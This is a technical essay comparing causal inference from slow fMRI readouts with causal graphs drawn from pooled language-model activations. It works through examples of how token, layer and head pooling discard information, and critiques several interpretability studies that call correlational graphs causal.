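The readout caused much of Granger causality's failure. On noiseless neural data sampled every 5 milliseconds, the same test recovered one of the networks perfectly. When the TR of the simulated scans rose from 1.2 to 3 seconds, the recall of Granger causality and GlobalMIT fell by more than 40%, even though the scans were lengthened to keep the number of measurements the same. FASK and Two-Step showed no significant change.

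Larger networks, which Sanchez-Romero and colleagues based on the wiring of the macaque brain, were harder:

| Simulated network | FASK: precision / recall | Two-Step: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 28 regions, 52 links | 75% / 79% | 52% / 76% |
| 67 regions, 161 links | 95% / 31% | 97% / 85% |
| The same, with some inhibitory links | 91% / 24% | 97% / 77% |
| 91 regions, 1,615 links | 99% / 2% | 82% / 28% |

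In the densest network, nearly every arrow from FASK was correct, but it found links between only 17 pairs of regions. It probably found so few partly because the simulated links were weak, as stronger ones made the network unstable. The researchers also tuned both methods' settings on similar networks with known answers, an advantage the methods would lack in a real study.

Tests on real scans gave both methods some support. In one, nine people judged whether pairs of words rhymed, and the researchers added the timing of the task as an extra variable. Brain activity cannot affect the task's schedule, so any arrow connected to this variable should point away from it. Both methods passed this test. In resting scans of the memory regions around the hippocampus, they agreed on most links but drew one in opposite directions. Neither consistently found the main pathway into the hippocampus in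 the pooled data.

These methods need the signal to be non-Gaussian, but *Causal Discovery for fMRI data* (2023) warns that many popular ways of cleaning fMRI data make it Gaussian. Researchers still disagree about whether BOLD signals are non-Gaussian enough even before cleaning, although Sanchez-Romero and colleagues found significant skew in both of their real datasets. Hidden regions are another problem. Two-Step can in theory allow for them, but the researchers did not test this, and none of the other methods they compared is guaranteed to handle them.

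*Whole-brain causal discovery using fMRI* presents CaLLTiF, a method that combines lagged and same-time relationships. CaLLTiF was more accurate than every alternative its developers tested on simulated scans based on the macaque brain. In human resting scans, most of the links it found were same-time links, as expected if most neural influence passes between regions in less than one TR.

### Which fast networks fit a slow graph?

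A researcher can also search for every fast network that could have produced a slow graph. David Danks and Sergey Plis showed in 2013 that there is generally more than one, even with unlimited data.

Suppose a scanner records every second step, and the slow graph shows three regions that each influence only themselves. Four fast networks fit:

| Fast network | X's activity passes to | Y's activity passes to | Z's activity passes to |
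|---|---|---|---|
| No links between regions | X | Y | Z |
| X and Y drive each other | Y | X | Z |
| X and Z drive each other | Z | Y | X |
| Y and Z drive each other | X | Z | Y |

The table shows where activity goes during the step that the scanner skips. By the next recorded step, the activity has returned to where it started. If every link keeps 90% of the activity and all the regions receive inputs with the same distribution, the recorded data have exactly the same statistics in all four cases. Yet stimulating X would activate Y in only one of them. If the scanner might instead be recording every third step, two more networks fit the data. In both, activity travels around a ring of all three regions.

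Hyttinen and colleagues wrote the rules that connect fast and slow networks as logical constraints and gave them to a general-purpose solver, which lists the fast networks that satisfy them. Even deciding whether at least one fast network fits is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general solution, so there is probably no method that is efficient in every case. When the scanner recorded every second step and links were sparse, the solver could handle 65 regions within an hour. An earlier specialized algorithm by Plis, Danks and Jianyu Yang reached 35.

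A slow graph estimated from real data contains errors, and often no fast network fits it exactly. Hyttinen and colleagues therefore weight the presence or absence of each link by its reliability, and search for the fast network whose mismatches with the slow graph have the smallest total weight. This search is much slower. With 1,000 measurements, the solver found the best answer for networks of up to 12 regions.

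Assuming that every region influences its own next value would remove the ambiguity in the three-region example, because only the network with no links between regions meets that condition. The assumption is reasonable for brain regions, whose activity usually persists. But it creates a different problem when the scanner skips many steps, because a signal can stay in one region before moving to the next. The slow graph therefore has an arrow wherever the fast network has a path of k steps or fewer.

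In a network of five regions where each region can reach every other by some path, five steps are enough to fill the slow graph, giving every pair of regions arrows in both directions and a same-time link. There are 565,080 such networks, and they all produce the same slow graph. If each neural step takes 50 milliseconds, this happens at a TR of 250 milliseconds. At ordinary TRs, the presence or absence of links in the slow graph can reveal which regions are able to influence which, but not the wiring between regions that all influence one another. Any further information must come from the strengths of the links or the shapes of the signals.

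### Using later measurements in place of skipped ones

Several methods use this further information. Mingming Gong and colleagues showed in 2015 that non-Gaussian inputs can make the fast network identifiable when all influences are linear. Liu, Sun and colleagues aimed to identify the network without assuming linearity in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (2023).

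Suppose the scanner records every second step, and X at one measurement predicts Y at the next. X may drive Y directly, or only through a region M during the skipped step. The scanner misses M at that step but records it one step later. Because M influences its own future, the later value, M′, can be a proxy for the missing one.

If X affects Y only through M, then for any value x of X

p(Y | x) = Σ p(Y | m) p(m | x)

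p(M′ | x) = Σ p(M′ | m) p(m | x)

where the sums run over the possible values m of M. Both lines contain the same unknown weights, p(m | x). If M′ carries enough information about M, we can solve the second line for the weights and substitute them into the first. The distribution of Y is then a linear function of the distribution of M′. Liu and colleagues test for this relation and conclude that X drives Y directly if it fails. Their full algorithm first selects candidate links from the slow graph, then applies the test while allowing for other possible intermediaries and common causes.

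When the relation holds, they conclude that there is no direct link, but this step is less secure. Suppose M equals X plus noise of variance 1, M′ equals M plus noise of variance 1, and Y equals the average of X and M plus noise of variance 2. If all the noise is Gaussian and X is fixed at x, M′ has mean x and variance 2, while Y has mean x and variance 2.25. Adding Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 to M′ therefore reproduces the distribution of Y exactly. The relation is linear even though half of X's effect on Y is direct, so the test would miss this link with any amount of data.

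In simulations with five variables and a mixture of linear and nonlinear influences, the method outperformed four others, two of which also allowed for subsampling. These simulations kept one step in every two to five, whereas fMRI may record only one in 40. Accuracy fell slightly as the gaps grew, because successive measurements became less strongly related.

Liu and colleagues also applied their method to brain scans of 558 people in an Alzheimer's study, taken at the start and six months later. It traced the loss of tissue to the hippocampus and nearby regions, in agreement with clinical research. A method that ignored subsampling placed the source in the frontal lobe. These scans measured brain structure, so there was no blood response to remove. Both this method and Hyttinen and colleagues' treat each recorded value as an exact measurement of the hidden system at one moment. Researchers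 would have to deconvolve an fMRI signal before using either method on the neural activity behind it, and any error in the assumed timing of the blood response would carry over into the search.

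## What plays the part of the slow readout in a language model?

Neuroscientists who infer neural causes from a BOLD signal have to make assumptions about both the brain's wiring and its blood vessels. In a language model, the readout becomes coarse only when researchers pool the activations, and the information they lose depends on how they pool them.

### The full causal graph

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a transformer's activations as a grid, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. Let r(l, t) be the residual stream after layer l at token t. Each layer adds two updates to it:

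r(l, t) = r(l − 1, t) + attn(l, t) + ff(l, t)

The attention heads compute attn(l, t) from the previous layer's activations at tokens 1 to t. The feed-forward network computes ff(l, t) from r(l − 1, t) + attn(l, t). At layer 0, the residual stream contains only the token itself and its position.

These equations define a causal graph. The activation at layer 10 and token 50 has 50 possible direct causes, all in layer 9, and 500 possible causes in total, counting indirect ones. A model with 32 layers has about 16 million possible direct links for a text of 1,000 tokens.

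Layer order is a better counterpart of time than token order because influence within one pass always moves up through the layers. For example, the activation at layer 20 and token 3 cannot influence the one at layer 5 and token 7 while the model processes a given text, even though token 3 comes earlier.

It can do so only through the tokens that the model writes. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) calculates that each token carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A residual-stream vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up about 65,000 bits. Even so, a single token such as "not" can change the rest of a reply.

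Researchers often record activations by feeding a finished reply back into the model. This gives the same activations as the original generation, apart from rounding, but the model's outputs no longer feed back into its input, so changing an activation at layer 20 doesn't change the later tokens.

### No influence within a layer

These equations imply, though Meng and colleagues do not state it, that two residual-stream activations in the same layer cannot influence each other during a single pass, whatever their positions, because r(l, t) depends only on the layer below. If the two vary together, they must share causes in earlier layers or in the text, unless the researchers created the dependence by how they selected texts. So even an accurate graph that connects activations from only one layer cannot show influence between them within a pass.

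Suppose layer 4 marks token 3 as the start of a quotation. The mark remains after layer 5, where a head also uses it to label token 7 as part of the quotation. In recordings from layer 5, the mark at token 3 predicts the label at token 7, so a Granger test across many texts would find a link. But deleting the mark from the output of layer 5 would not change the label there, because the head took its information from layer 4. Layer 4 corresponds to the hidden region Z in the earlier example, which drove A after one step and B after two. The architecture of a transformer guarantees that such a source exists, while a neuroscientist can only suspect it.

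The deduction applies to activations recorded at the same point within a layer. In most transformers a layer's heads feed into its feed-forward network, so a head in layer 5 can influence a feed-forward neuron in layer 5. Two heads in layer 5 cannot influence each other, because the heads of a layer work in parallel and add their outputs separately, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains.

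Correlations within a layer can still be very strong. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, built graphs of attention heads from correlations between the heads' activity. They warn that shared input inflates correlations within a layer "by orders of magnitude". The strongest links in such a graph may therefore connect heads that cannot influence each other.

The deduction needs more care for some newer models. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) studies Qwen3.5 models, which alternate ordinary attention layers with recurrent ones. Each recurrent layer keeps a memory matrix and updates it at every token, so the memory at token 3 influences the memory at token 4 in the same layer. A graph of these memories could therefore show real influence. The layer's outputs still do not influence one another, because the memory takes its input from the layer below. *Massive Activations in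 Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other models with both types of layer, including Jamba, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear.

*Looped Transformers* (2026) covers models that run the same layers several times in one pass. Layers 5 and 8 in the first round can both influence layer 5 in the second. The deduction holds again if we count each round's layers separately, so that eight layers run four times count as 32. Tirosh and colleagues' model passes its 1,024 most likely next tokens, with their probabilities, to the next position along with the chosen token. This lets much more information travel from deep layers to shallow ones between steps.

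### What each readout discards

In the table, T is the number of tokens and L the number of layers. A linear probe has weights θ, so its score at one token is θ·r(l, t). A head adds the vector o(t), with length ‖o(t)‖, to the residual stream at token t.

| Readout | Formula | What it discards | Closest operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | (1/T) Σₜ r(l, t) | Which tokens contributed, and in what order | Temporal averaging, with the whole text as one block |
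| Last token | r(l, T) | Earlier tokens, except for what attention has carried forward | Subsampling |
| Maximum | maxₜ θ·r(l, t) | The position of the peak and all lower scores | None of the three |
| Rolling average over w tokens | (1/w)[r(l, t) + … + r(l, t − w + 1)] | Nothing, if it starts at the first token and we keep every value | Smoothing |
| Layer average | (1/L) Σₗ r(l, t) | Which layers contributed, and in what order | Averaging, over layers instead of time |
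| One scalar per head | ‖o(t)‖ | The direction of the head's output | Averaging over space, as in a region of interest |
| One layer alone | r(l, 1), …, r(l, T) for a single l | All other layers | Subsampling, over layers instead of time |

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) applies several of these pooling rules to probe scores. With a linear probe, averaging the activations over tokens and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and then averaging the scores. If we take a maximum instead of a mean, the order matters. Researchers who need a vector can take the maximum of each coordinate separately, but the result may combine numbers from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed.

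The same work includes a softmax rule, which gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. A setting called the temperature controls how much more. At a very high temperature the rule is almost a mean, and at a very low one it is almost a maximum.

Researchers often combine several operations. One method in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) subsamples tokens and then averages over layers. It takes the last token's activation in every layer, compares it with a direction that represents a concept, and averages the resulting scores. The main comparison in *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) subsamples layers before pooling tokens. It covers 19 ways of pooling tokens, one of which turned out to duplicate the mean, and uses a single layer from each model, chosen by how well a probe on the token mean performed there.

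### When two features swap places

Suppose two texts have four tokens each, and we track two features, a and b. In the first text, a appears at the second token and b at the third. In the second text, they swap places. Each feature has a value of 8 where it appears and 0 elsewhere.

| Readout | a before b | b before a |
|---|---|---|
| Token mean | a = 2, b = 2 | a = 2, b = 2 |
| Last token | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 0 |
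| Maximum | a = 8, b = 8 | a = 8, b = 8 |
| Rolling average over two tokens | a = 0 4 4 0, b = 0 0 4 4 | a = 0 0 4 4, b = 0 4 4 0 |

Only the rolling average distinguishes the two texts. We can even recover the original values from it by doubling each average and subtracting the previous token's original value, which turns 0 4 4 0 back into 0 8 0 0. An error at the start would never fade, but we know that nothing comes before the first token and that the recording is exact. If we then keep only the largest rolling average, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* also does, we lose the order, because both features have a value of 4 in both texts.

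More elaborate pooling may not help. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests two alternatives to the mean. Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token. Covariance pooling averages products of features, so it records which features occur together. In the example, the average product of a and b is 0 in both texts, but it would be 16 if both features appeared at the same token. Covariance pooling can therefore show whether a and b occur at the same token, but not which comes first. Shuffling the recorded activations would not change the result of either method.

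The example assumes that each activation describes only its own token. In a real model, the third token can attend to the second, and the model may write a feature there that means "a came earlier". The token mean would include this feature, and a probe could use it to recover the order. Sarfati and colleagues note that individual activations already contain information about preceding tokens, though in a compressed and filtered form. Averaging therefore discards the order of the activations but can retain some of the information about order that the activations contain.

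### What the last token misses

Attention also makes the last token more informative than a random sample would be. It mixes earlier tokens by weight, which is a kind of smoothing, although its weights depend on the text while an HRF's weights are roughly fixed. Reading the last token resembles taking one sample of a smoothed signal.

How much that sample contains depends on the layer. After the top layer, the last token's activation fully determines the next-token probabilities. At lower layers it does not, because later layers can still bring in information from earlier positions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about any single activation and concludes that reading more activations can only raise the limit on what a monitor could learn.

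An experiment by Meng and colleagues shows that a model's answer can depend on activations at tokens before the last one. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the tokens that name the subject. This lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one activation at a time. Restoring the one at layer 15 on the last token of the subject ("Needle") recovered 8.7 points. A last-token readout of layer 15 would instead record the activation at "downtown". That activation would contain the fact only if attention had already copied it there, and Meng and colleagues propose that this copying happens in high layers.

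### A vector that comes and goes

Averaging over layers has a less obvious effect, because the residual stream is a running sum. As Elhage and colleagues explain, information that a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. They found hints that some heads and neurons delete information by adding its negative to the stream.

Suppose a model has 32 layers. Layer 5 writes a vector v, and layer 20 erases it by writing −v. The vector is present after 15 of the layers, 5 to 19, so the average over all layers contains 15/32 of v. An activation taken only from layer 10 would contain all of v, while one from layer 25 or the last layer would contain none of it.

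For a general formula, let u(k, t) be the total update that layer k makes at token t. This update is present after layer k and every later layer, so the layer average is

r(0, t) + Σₖ [(L − k + 1)/L] u(k, t)

The first layer's update has a weight of 1 and the last layer's a weight of 1/32, so a plain average over layers gives more weight to earlier updates. The example agrees with the formula, since v has a weight of 28/32 when layer 5 writes it and −13/32 when layer 20 erases it.

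Vectors with very different histories can contribute equally to the layer average. A vector that layer 10 writes and layer 25 erases also contributes 15/32 of itself, as does one that layer 18 writes and no layer erases. If v is the vector from layer 5 and w is the one from layer 18, v may have helped to produce w, but not the reverse, because the architecture runs the layers in order. The average discards that order, so it contains equal shares of v and w and doesn't show which came first.

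If we keep all the layers, we can recover each update exactly by subtracting r(k − 1, t) from r(k, t). We can therefore undo the smoothing from the running sum, so only the averaging loses information.

### One number for each head

Li and colleagues use the most explicit counterpart of fMRI. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, they replace each head's output at every token, a vector of 4,096 numbers, with the vector's length. They call this length the "BOLD analog". The model becomes a network of 1,024 nodes, one for each head.

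The name fits in one respect, since a BOLD signal also combines the activity of many neurons into one value. But the head's output is more like an average over a brain region. It has a separate value for every token and no lag, so it lacks the slowness that causes most of the trouble in fMRI.

The length of a head's output doesn't capture its direction, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A head that writes v and a head that writes −v have outputs of the same length, so storing a piece of information looks identical to erasing it. If a head marks some words as French and others as German with equally long vectors, the measured length stays constant even though the output changes. A correlation between two heads shows that they are active on the same tokens, but they could be reinforcing each other, canceling each other out or doing unrelated work.

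### Where the comparison with fMRI fails

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists several advantages that researchers who study artificial networks have over neuroscientists. Most of the differences in the table appear there or follow from the equations above.

| | fMRI | Language model activations |
|---|---|---|
| Recording noise | From the body and the scanner | None |
| Delay | Seconds, and different in each region | None |
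| Order of influence | Researchers must infer it | The architecture fixes it |
| Wiring | Partly known, with uncertain strengths | Every connection and weight is available |
| Discarded detail | Lost for good | Researchers can run the model again |
| Source of the coarseness | Blood vessels and scanner speed | The researcher's choice |

Reversed links in fMRI come mainly from the delay in the blood-flow response. Pooled activations have no such delay, so researchers don't have to correct for it. They can also see how pooling distorts the data by reading its formula.

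The absence of noise only partly helps, because the information that pooling discards can act like noise. Suppose head A is in layer 5 and head B is in layer 10, and we record only the length of each head's output. B may respond to the direction of A's output, which the recorded length leaves out. B's past values can then improve the prediction of A's length at the next token, which falsely suggests that B influences A. Measurement noise creates the same false reverse link in fMRI.

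We can rule out this error because we know the model's wiring. When the model processes a fixed text, nothing in layer 10 can influence layer 5, so we can delete the link from B to A without looking at the data. A false link from layer 5 to layer 10 is harder to catch because the architecture permits it. Such a link can appear when a head in each layer responds separately to the text's topic.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that measurement choices shape every inference about a mechanism, in models as well as in brains. Even experiments that change activations directly can give different answers depending on how researchers corrupt the input and score the result. Exact recording makes this dependence easy to test, though it doesn't remove it. A researcher with access to a model can pool the same activations in several ways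 and see whether the inferred causal graph changes, while a neuroscientist can't rescan the same brain activity with a faster scanner.

Researchers pool anyway for practical reasons, including storage. *PoolBench* contains 37,693 passages, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long. If they averaged 400 tokens, the full residual-stream activations of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 4 terabytes at 16 bits per number. Storing only each passage's token mean from a single layer would take about 300 megabytes. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies a model that processes both images and text, computes running statistics instead of keeping the full activations for its whole collection. For its main analyses, it uses a fixed rule of reading the last token of the prompt.

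Averaging activations over tokens is also simple and fast. A standard linear probe needs an input of fixed size, and averaging provides one for texts of any length. A monitor that checks a model while it writes can update the mean with one addition per token, without storing the earlier activations. But researchers have to choose the monitor's readout in advance. They can later examine what it discarded only if someone has kept the text and still has access to the same model.

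## Do graphs drawn from coarse activations show real causal links?

Several research groups have drawn graphs from pooled or condensed activations, with features, neurons, attention heads or psychological symptoms as the nodes, and some call the links causal. Whether a link could be causal depends on where its two nodes are in the model and on what the researchers averaged out before fitting the graph. Testing whether it is causal usually requires an experiment on the running model.

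### Concepts within one layer

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, set out to learn which internal features interact during multistep reasoning, and in what order. They ran GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers, on three sets of test questions, using 300 questions per set. For each question, they recorded the residual stream at layer 12 and averaged it over all the tokens.

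They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a larger set. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Here, each averaged activation became a combination of 13 features out of 256. Meherab and colleagues kept the 64 features that were active most often and fitted a linear model:

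C ≈ CW

C has one row per question and one column per feature, and W contains the weight of the arrow from each feature to every other feature. One penalty in the fit removes weak arrows and another removes loops. Each of the three finished graphs has between 226 and 260 arrows.

Averaging over tokens removes any order in which the features appeared, so the graph can be fitted only to how they vary together from question to question. A more basic problem is that all 64 features come from layer 12. Activations in one layer cannot influence one another during a single pass, so none of the arrows can represent one feature acting on another.

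The direction of an arrow can also depend on the scale of the features. Suppose that X and Y both average zero, X has a variance of 1, Y has a variance of 4, and their correlation is 0.6. Because loops are forbidden, the graph can include an arrow in only one direction, and the fit selects the one that leaves less total variance unexplained. An arrow from X to Y leaves all of X's variance and 64% of Y's unexplained, which comes to 1 + 2.56 = 3.56. An arrow from Y to X leaves 4 + 0.64 = 4.64, so the fit draws the arrow from X to Y. If we measure X in units a quarter of the size, its variance becomes 16. The two totals become 18.56 and 14.24, and the arrow reverses, although nothing about the model or the questions has changed.

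Meherab and colleagues see signs of reasoning in the shapes of their graphs. The most chain-like graph came from LogiQA, a set of logic problems, and they consider its shape consistent with step-by-step deduction. But they also report that their LogiQA prompts contained almost no words, because the dataset stores the context of each problem separately. If GPT-2 received the prompts in that form, the chain cannot reflect deduction.

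### A causal score computed without the model

The main evidence for calling these graphs causal is a "causal fidelity score". To calculate it, Meherab and colleagues set one feature to zero and measure how much the features at the ends of its arrows change. They compare features with many outgoing arrows with features chosen at random. The score averages 5.65 for the graphs and about 1 for random features.

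This sounds like an experiment on GPT-2, but the quantity that changes is CW, the prediction of the fitted model. GPT-2 never runs again. For question n, the predicted value of feature j is

[CW]ₙⱼ = Σᵢ cₙᵢwᵢⱼ

so setting feature i to zero changes the prediction by exactly cₙᵢwᵢⱼ. The effect of feature i adds up these changes over all the questions and averages them over the features that i points to with a weight above 0.01. It follows that

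effect of i = (total activation of i) × (average weight of those arrows)

Both numbers are available as soon as the fit is finished. A graph with every arrow backwards could score just as well.

The score is the effect of a well-connected feature divided by the effect of a random one, with each ratio capped at 10. Meherab and colleagues note that many ratios reach the cap because a random feature often has no outgoing arrows and therefore no effect. If half of the features had no outgoing arrows and the other half all had equal effects, a feature chosen for its arrows would score 10 against half of the random features and 1 against the rest, for an average of 5.5. That is close to the published 5.65, even though the chosen features in this example have no more effect than any other feature with an arrow.

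In the same example, comparing two random features would give an average score of 2.75, so chance does not generally produce a score of 1. The published value for random features is 1.032 for all three sets of questions, which is odd for three different graphs. Meherab and colleagues describe 5.65 as a lower bound because of the cap, and suggest comparing only with random features that have outgoing arrows. If the cap stays the same, that change could lower the score but not raise it.

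Two other ways of choosing features scored 3.38 and 2.48. They select features with variable or large values, whether or not those features have arrows, so a score that rewards arrows puts these methods at a disadvantage. The graphs may still usefully summarize which concepts occur together in these questions. Meherab and colleagues advise treating the graphs as partial evidence.

### Keeping the tokens in order

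Researchers don't have to average over tokens. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, keep every token and model each feature as a weighted sum of features at earlier tokens, other features at the same token, and independent noise. They prove that, under several further assumptions, enough data would determine both the features and the links between them.

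The guarantee applies to data generated by such a process, which a single transformer layer is not, because its activations come from the layer below. In Song and colleagues' equation, the noise would have to represent the input from the layer below that the other features do not predict, and be independent across features. A new word often activates several features together, which violates the independence condition.

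Some of the links across tokens could still be causal if the model is writing its own text, because the words it chooses affect its later activations. This does not apply to links within a token. When the model is reading a finished text, both kinds of link show only that some activations help predict others.

### Symptoms that spread from answer to answer

*Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) has a better match between data and method. The researchers asked whether language models contain something like the networks described in the network theory of mental disorders, in which symptoms such as guilt and hopelessness keep one another going. They studied twelve models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, and twelve symptoms, six associated with depression and six with mania.

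To measure the symptoms, Lee and colleagues trained a version of a sparse autoencoder on labeled sentences, using activations averaged over each sentence's tokens. The autoencoder gives each sentence twelve values, one per symptom. They averaged these values over four evenly spaced layers of the model.

In each of 50 rounds, the models answered the same 30 questions about themselves, such as "Do you tend to feel guilty when faced with an accusation?" The prompt for each question included the other 29 questions with the model's answers from the previous round, in random order. It did not include the model's previous answer to that question, or anything from any round before that.

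During the first 25 rounds, the researchers steered one symptom by adding its vector to the residual stream while the model wrote. They did this only for the four questions closest to that symptom, then stopped steering for the last 25 rounds. Other symptoms also rose, mainly those from the same disorder, and many stayed high after steering stopped.

This design removes the main problem with slow sampling, because each recorded round is exactly one step of influence. The model writes each answer without seeing the others in the same round, so any influence between answers must run from one round to the next, and the time order is known in advance.

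The steering is also a real intervention on the model. It shows, without relying on any fitted graph, that pushing the model toward guilt in a few answers changes its later answers to other questions.

### What the symptom graph leaves open

The graph is a stronger claim because it separates direct links from indirect ones. Lee and colleagues fitted it to the 25 steered rounds, using ten runs for each of the twelve symptoms. They allowed only links from one round to the next and kept those that appeared in at least 70% of 1,000 resampled versions of the data. The resulting graph had dense loops among the depression symptoms and among the mania symptoms, and far fewer links between the two groups.

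Before drawing the graph, Lee and colleagues averaged the activations over tokens and layers, took the largest value of each symptom within every group of five related answers, and summed these values across the six groups. If each answer had 20 tokens, a round would involve 2,400 activations from the four layers, which pooling would reduce to 12 numbers for the graph. Those numbers cannot show whether a sentence expressed guilt before or after low self-esteem, or which layer produced either one.

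The model passes its written answers from one round to the next, not the 12 symptom values. Those values describe how the model represents the answers, much as a BOLD signal reflects neural activity but does not drive what the neurons do next. The answers also contain much that the 12 symptoms leave out, including their general tone.

A hidden tone could create the loops in the graph. Suppose that tone has a variance of 1 and keeps 90% of its value from round to round. The recorded values of guilt and low self-esteem each equal the tone plus independent noise of variance ½, and neither symptom affects the other. If we predict the next value of either symptom from the current values of both, each current value gets a weight of 0.36. A graph of these weights would show each symptom driving the other as strongly as it drives itself.

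Lee and colleagues assume that no such hidden cause exists, and acknowledge that this assumption is strong and often hard to justify. Steering only partly compensates for this weakness. If steering guilt darkens the tone and the darker tone lowers self-esteem, then guilt does affect self-esteem, but a direct arrow between the two is still wrong.

The fitting procedure may also add false links because it assumes that steering guilt directly changes only the recorded value of guilt. A sentence written under that steering might also express low self-esteem, and the researchers' training sentences often carry several labels. Since the procedure has no link from the steering to low self-esteem, it may fit the rise in low self-esteem with an arrow from guilt in the previous round.

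The strengths of the arrows come from the fitted model, as in the concept graphs. Lee and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each symptom from its supposed causes, nudged one cause, and calculated how the prediction changed. Unlike Meherab and colleagues, they had also steered the real models, so they could test the graph directly by fitting it without the runs that steer guilt, then checking whether it predicts what happens in those runs.

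Lee and colleagues conclude that the links may exist in the models' "internals". In this experiment, though, each round influences the next through text. In a related test, all twelve models read answers written by three of the larger ones, followed by an instruction to respond normally. Answers expressing several symptoms were harder to override than answers expressing one, except in most of the models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. If one model can pick up a state from another's writing, that state is at least partly a property of the writing.

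### Attention heads that act alike

Li and colleagues make a more limited claim for their graph, which connects attention heads whose outputs grow and shrink in length on the same tokens. They first remove the part of each head's signal that follows the length of the residual stream, to reduce the effect of shared input.

fMRI researchers do something similar when they subtract the average signal of the whole brain. The correction is incomplete in a transformer, because heads read the whole residual-stream vector and not just its length. If two heads both respond to French words, and French and English words produce streams of the same length, the correction leaves their correlation untouched.

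Li and colleagues tested the method on a known feature of Llama-3.1-8B. The 32 heads in each layer form eight groups of four, and the heads in a group share the weights that determine what information they can get from each token. Before collecting any data from the model, they predicted that heads in the same group would be more strongly connected. The average correlation strength was 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups in the same layer.

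The method therefore detects real shared wiring in the model. But every pair in this comparison consists of two heads in the same layer, which cannot influence each other, so the graph's clearest success is in finding links that are not causal.

A head can influence heads in later layers, but for these pairs the activity graph agrees much less with the wiring. Li and colleagues calculated from the weights how strongly each head could affect each later one. Across Llama's forward pairs, this capacity had a correlation of only 0.075 with the activity graph, falling to 0.011 in the last third of the layers. The graph is therefore a poor guide to the wiring, but the weak agreement doesn't prove the graph wrong, because a model may not use a strong connection on a given text.

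Li and colleagues compared their graph of GPT-2 Small with a circuit of 26 heads that other researchers had found by intervening on the model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and its heads have seven roles. The team divided the graph into communities and measured their overlap with these roles on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.37, compared with about 0.17 when the roles were shuffled and 0.05 for a model with random weights. This suggests that heads with the same role tend to act alike, which could help researchers decide where to look for a circuit.

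Li and colleagues acknowledge that functional connectivity is "correlational, not causal", and that establishing causal relationships still requires interventions.

### Important neurons, untested links

Other studies inspired by fMRI draw their graphs and then experiment on the running model. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses independent component analysis, a standard way of dividing fMRI recordings into networks of regions that act together. The paper applies this method to the outputs of the feed-forward layers in three models, treating each number in each layer's output as a neuron.

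They then set the neurons in ten such networks to zero. In GPT-2, which they had trained further on each task, this affected less than 2% of the neurons but did far more damage than disabling 15% at random:

| Task | Accuracy of the intact model | 15% of neurons disabled at random | Ten networks disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 92% | 91% | 54% |
| Sorting news by topic | 86% | 85% | 56% |
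| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 78% | 74% | 58% |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 79% | 79% | 74% |

The effect was even greater in Qwen2.5-3B, where accuracy on reviews fell from 84% to zero. Since guessing would get about half the answers right, a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. The neurons were necessary for coherent text, but the result doesn't link them to any particular task.

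Disabling a group of neurons also doesn't show that they work as a network, because it tests their effect on the model's output rather than on one another. A random group is a weak comparison as well, because the analysis may have found neurons with unusually large outputs. A better comparison would disable the same number of large-output neurons that belong to no network.

The networks were also less consistent in the larger models. Liu and colleagues looked for ten template networks in each model's activity on individual texts, using the same number of texts for each model. They found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models spread their processing across more networks than the analysis extracted.

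Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) include the comparison with highly active neurons in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. They correlate every pair of neurons in a layer across the tokens of a text and call the resulting matrix the model's neural topology. In GPT-2, a probe trained on these matrices explained 91% of the variation in how well the model predicted a text, compared with 39% for a probe trained on the activations themselves.

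The paper describes the activations as a time series, but the correlation matrix ignores their order. Each correlation compares two neurons at the same token, so shuffling the tokens after recording would leave it unchanged. Both neurons are in the same layer, so neither can influence the other. The probe's success shows that the correlations contain a good deal of information about the text and how well the model handles it.

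To test whether models use this structure, Zheng and colleagues disabled 1% of the neurons in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models. Disabling the neurons with the strongest connections cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 45% to 70%. Disabling the most active neurons cut it by less, though still by at least 20%, and disabling random neurons had almost no effect. Connectivity therefore predicts a neuron's importance better than activity does.

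Zheng and colleagues go further and call this causal evidence that models use their topology. But setting a neuron to zero removes everything it contributes to later layers, so it doesn't isolate the role of the neuron's correlations with its neighbors. The model also couldn't pass information through those correlations.

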